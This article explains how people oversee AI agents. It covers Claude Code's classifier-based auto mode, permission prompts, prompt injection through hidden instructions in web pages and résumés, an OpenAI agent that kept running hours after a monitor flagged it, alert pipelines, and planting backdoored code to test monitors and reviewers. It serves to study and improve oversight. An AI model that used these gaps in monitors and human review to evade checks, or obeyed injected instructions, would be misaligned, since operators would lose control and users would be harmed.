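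On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks most actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project, because reading changes nothing and users can usually undo the edits.

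When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 actions on average, so a session that reaches that limit has probably run into something unusual. The classifier could also be misjudging repeated attempts at one harmless task.

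The user goes a long time without having to decide anything, then has to step in when the agent's work has become difficult. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. One engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Someone who returns to a blocked agent in the morning has to work out what it did overnight before they can judge its next request.

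Some customers approve certain actions themselves. At Gusto, a software company where about 10% of recent sessions included a block, an engineer turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Anthropic chose to publicise these cases, but they show how people can save their attention for actions that affect others or are hard to undo.

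Simon Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that nobody can review actions safely by clicking "OK" every few steps, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

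The objection that 11% of dangerous actions still get through applies even more to manual approval, since the testers let through 86%. The objection matters most if people respond to the new default by giving agents riskier work. An agent that attempts ten times as many dangerous actions does more damage with 11% getting through than the original agent did with 86%.

### Interrupting instead of approving

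Users who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people shift toward this approach as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more turns, which are the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

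Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to actively monitoring them. Another possibility is that users who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt actions they would previously have rejected. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing information or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes files can finish before anyone has read it.

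Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked people how often they did this for seven types of action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Developers can inspect finished code later, but an action can expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

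Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The difference remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. They suggest that some developers rely on watching the agent instead. Approving without close review can also be sensible for a familiar, low-risk command, so the habit is not necessarily a mistake.

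Many developers say they pay more attention to riskier requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission prompts and could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges.

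In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that stood out from the routine ones. The study in effect tested whether people can skim routine prompts and still read the dangerous ones. This strategy would be efficient if it worked, but people have to read a prompt to find out that it deserves a closer look.

### What a prompt would have to show

People also approve unsafe actions even when they read the prompt, because what makes the action unsafe may have happened in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices.

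The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about requests like this, half of which were unsafe. Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
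| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When people had more information, they approved fewer unsafe requests, but they were also slightly more reluctant to approve safe ones. The benefit of stating the overall effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, doing so reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

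Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a short session where every second request was unsafe. They would probably miss a larger share in real work, where unsafe requests are rare. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours, so detailed prompts are practical only if there are few of them.

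The statements in the experiment were always correct, which a system in real use can't guarantee. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built to produce the statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on them would have had no warning of the rest.

People can also run many checks on an agent's work and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and looked at the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although they found the defects much more often in some tasks than in others. A supervisor's activity and confidence are therefore poor signs that supervision is working.

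Supervising an agent is even harder when someone has manipulated it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate when a hidden note in a résumé had biased the agent. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Warnings were more effective when they interrupted the work and were easy to check.

Preventing an agent's bad actions may be easier than catching them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, in a study with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success in stopping a problematic action nearly as much once it was visible.

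## Designing oversight that depends on people acting on alerts

An alert prevents harm only if every step of the response works, so the chance of success is a product:

success rate = P(detect) × P(notice) × P(believe) × P(in time) × P(correct)

Each probability counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps. P(believe), for instance, is the share of true alerts that people believe once they have noticed them. The success rates in this table are made up, but none of them looks alarming:

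| Step | Success rate | Whole response if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 95% | 62% |
| Noticing the alert | 95% | 62% |
| Believing it | 80% | 73% |
| Acting in time | 90% | 65% |
| Acting correctly | 90% | 65% |

Each step works at least 80% of the time, but the whole response works only 58% of the time. Five equally reliable steps would each have to work about 98% of the time for the whole response to work 90% of the time.

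Improving the weakest step offers the largest gain. A perfect detector would add only three percentage points, while getting people to believe every true alert would add almost 15. An operator that has measured only its detector could easily spend money improving the wrong step.

### How the steps affect each other

A change to one step often changes another. Suppose the operator lowers the alert threshold, which raises detection from 95% to 99%. If nothing else changed, the whole response would succeed 61% of the time. But if the extra false alarms cut the chance that people believe an alert from 80% to 70%, success would fall to 53%.

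Steps can also fail together. Suppose half the alerts come at quiet times, when people notice all of them, believe 95%, and always act promptly and correctly. The other half come at busy times, when people notice 90%, believe 65% of those, and complete each of the last two steps 80% of the time. The averages match the table, but the response succeeds 90% of the time at quiet times and 36% at busy times, or 63% overall. Multiplying the averages gives 58%, which greatly overstates success at busy times, when emergencies are more likely.

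The formula also leaves out problems that people catch without an alert. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for the US food assistance programme in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when staff checked only flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors among them. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed, raised the number to 24. Correcting all the real errors in flagged cases, without ordinary reviews, raised it only to 21.

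### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system "in a safe state". They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

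These duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no figure for how many of a system's errors overseers should catch, how quickly they should respond or how many cases one person may handle. A company could therefore provide a stop button and a course on automation bias without finding out whether its staff would press the button. The course may also have little effect, since warning students about an aid's mistakes in the spacecraft experiment had less effect than letting them see some. Technical standards could add performance tests, but the article doesn't require them.

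For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. But if the same lookalikes fool both people, the rate stays at 20%.

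AI reviewers have the same weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by groups of AI agents, cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges made so many of the same errors that the panel provided only about two independent votes.

### Blame, and the case for keeping people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of a risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always follows the score. Green argues that this creates a false sense of security, which lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for an algorithm's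 harms to the people operating it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

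Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that designers, managers and regulators had created the conditions in which those actions seemed reasonable. She also discusses the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the automation and step in when needed. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. Investigators don't always look only at the person closest to an accident, though. The NTSB, for example, criticized Ford's monitoring.

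Neither argument implies that removing people would make these systems safer. Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

In some cases, only a person is likely to make the right decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release can't cover it all, and reviewing finished output misses some errors too. Someone has to judge the agent's actions as they happen. A person may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a customer has just died or that a database is the only copy. Some alerts also help only if a person acts on them.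 After a sepsis alert, for example, someone still has to give the patient antibiotics.

### Seconds and hours

When people have only seconds to respond to an alert, designers have to settle most of the response beforehand, through a simple rule, training, and a fallback in case the person does nothing. A driver, for example, has perhaps ten seconds to answer a takeover request. Someone reviewing a flagged loan application may have all afternoon. People with that much time can look at evidence and ask a colleague, and the main dangers are a long queue and a superficial check.

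More time doesn't guarantee a careful check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers read a paper with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training packages helped only a little.

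People who review one decision at a time can miss problems that only show up across many decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and gives the example of an AI system that transcribes and scores job interviews but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. A recruiter doing real-time oversight can ignore a suspicious score and judge that applicant independently. People doing systemic oversight can stop the scoring altogether, and those responsible for compliance can also propose ways to make it fairer. The recruiter might need hundreds of interviews to see the pattern, so asking them to be more vigilant would not solve the problem.

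Because an AI agent may keep working while someone reviews its behaviour, a decision that should take hours can become urgent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. Pausing the run when the monitor flagged it would have saved more than two and a half hours, compared with about seven minutes from making the monitor twice as fast.

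### When nobody answers

A safe default is what a system does if nobody responds to its alert. A Level 3 car begins a controlled stop, and a coding agent waiting for approval keeps waiting.

Defaults can help more than perfecting any single human step. In the illustration at the start, 30% of all problems trigger an alert that people overlook, disbelieve or answer too late. If a default handled nine in ten of those problems, the whole response would succeed about 85% of the time instead of 58%. Perfecting the weakest human step would raise the success rate only to 73%.

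But this assumes that people who disbelieve an alert leave it alone. If they press "dismiss" and that cancels the default, success rises only to 69%. A designer therefore has to decide whether dismissing an alert should cancel the default immediately, or only after the person gives a reason or a second person agrees. This decision matters most where people dismiss many false alarms, since they may dismiss a true one too.

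Stopping isn't always safe, either. A car that halts in a motorway lane becomes a stationary obstacle like the ones in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and an agent that pauses halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. Stopping by default also interrupts work needlessly each time an alert is false. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, so people would probably soon abandon a rule that stopped work at every flag. An automatic pause is more practical if it applies only to actions that are hard to undo or to the most serious flags.

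A default also can't help with problems the system never detects. To catch those, an operator needs another method, such as routine checks of cases that raised no alert.

### Fewer alerts and better evidence

An operator can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold. In the illustration, if this cut detection from 95% to 90%, people would have to believe more than 84% of true alerts, up from 80%, to make up for it. In most workplaces, it isn't known whether they would, but an operator can find out by raising the threshold for some teams and comparing their responses to true alerts with those of other teams.

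Another way is to let software screen the alerts first. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer after automated filtering and summarising. If 100 of each week's flagged transcripts showed serious misbehaviour and the filters chose 50 at random, reviewers would see a serious case about once every 20 weeks. Human review at this scale can therefore be only as good as the filters' ranking. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

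Buyers can't tell from accuracy scores alone how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. With 1,000 tasks a day, that is 96 extra reviews a day.

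Showing evidence beside the alert addresses belief and correctness, as the more informative permission prompts did. But evidence that makes checking easier doesn't always make it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. People missed small but important errors in the usual long list of steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

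A reassuring signal can be harmful if people take it as proof. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programmers knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and some of the agent's code passed those checks despite containing a defect. In the first round, the programmers fixed 28% of these silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

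The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that a longer look would have revealed the missed defects. But evidence is useful only if people have time to examine it, so it is more worth providing when they have hours to decide. For a takeover request, the most useful evidence is probably whatever the driver can see at a glance, such as where the hazard is.

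### Breaks, workload and practice

EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, probably because of laboratory research on vigilance. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes two studies of longer sessions. In the first, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, either without a break or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Both groups detected threats equally well throughout, but those without breaks reported more distress.

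The second study followed screeners at a European airport for four months. One group could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, and their detection of planted threats declined during a session only when they had to inspect many images a minute. They could stop early if they felt tired, so their results may be better than they would have been with a fixed hour. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

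These screeners maintained their performance better than Mackworth's clock watchers, perhaps because they had to make a decision about every image instead of waiting for something to happen. The airport results suggest that an operator choosing a shift pattern may find that limiting the number of cases per minute matters as much as limiting the length of each session.

Staffing also has to allow for surges in flags. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take about two years. Reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency, but they might then check less carefully. Extra reviewers have to be trained before the emergency and paid even if they aren't needed for months.

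Reviewers also need practice in the work they would take over, although nobody has established how much. An operator could have them handle some cases without the AI system each week, though this takes time and may lead to more errors in those cases. The operator could then compare their unaided results from month to month and increase the practice if the results get worse.

### Planted test cases

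Airports measure screeners' performance with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who presses the button for a suspected threat learns at once whether it was planted. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and they see threats more often.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' detection rates for these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items.

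Scores on the planted images were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the planted images, some of which look artificial. They also got better at finding planted images over the four years, possibly because they had begun to recognise them. Images that nearly every screener catches don't help distinguish good screeners from weak ones, so Buser and colleagues recommend replacing them.

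A fair score also needs many planted cases. With about 100 per screener, the reliability was 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first impression, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted images per screener in half a year.

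Planted cases carry a less obvious risk. A screener who flags a suspicious object and learns that it wasn't planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Covert tests with real objects help guard against this mistake and also test the bag search that follows a flag.

Occasional tests may not keep people alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller, but the result suggests that a quarterly drill would do little to keep people alert between drills.

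Testing people with planted cases is harder when they have only seconds to respond. A car maker can't stage a crash on a motorway. It could issue a test takeover request on an empty road, but the driver would experience this as a false alarm, and too many false alarms could weaken the response to a real request. Surprise tests in a simulator avoid this problem, but they can't show how a driver would respond after months of uneventful commuting.

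### Measuring the whole response

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on AI oversight uses artificial checking tasks, and much of the other work is conceptual. An operator can't look up how well its own staff will do, so it has to measure their performance.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as code with a backdoor, among all of an AI company's agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but this report found no published test of the human reviewers. US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples.

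Planting the cases in the activity that the system checks tests every step, whereas putting them straight into a reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer. Suppose an operator plants 200 cases in the activity and records what happens to each. The system flags 190, and reviewers open 181 of those, judge 145 to be real, act on 130 in time and handle 117 correctly. The whole response has succeeded 58.5% of the time, as in the illustration. The largest loss, 36 cases, came when reviewers looked at a true alert and didn't believe it.

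The operator should also plant harmless cases that resemble dangerous ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted flaw. Small tests can mislead too, since a team that catches all 20 planted cases could still have a true catch rate as low as 86%. People who suspect a test may try harder than usual, so the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

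Real alerts allow two more measurements. The first is the share of true alerts that people acted on, which requires someone to establish later which alerts were true. The share of all alerts that people acted on is much easier to calculate but, like a hospital's override rate, means little by itself. The second measurement is time, which Pistillo and colleagues divide into the delays from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. The slowest responses matter more than the average, and alerts that nobody answered have to be counted too.

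An operator can decide in advance how to respond if these numbers get worse. For example, it might run fewer agents whenever reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted flaws or take more than an hour to stop a serious one. The amount of work the agents do would then depend on how much of it people can oversee.
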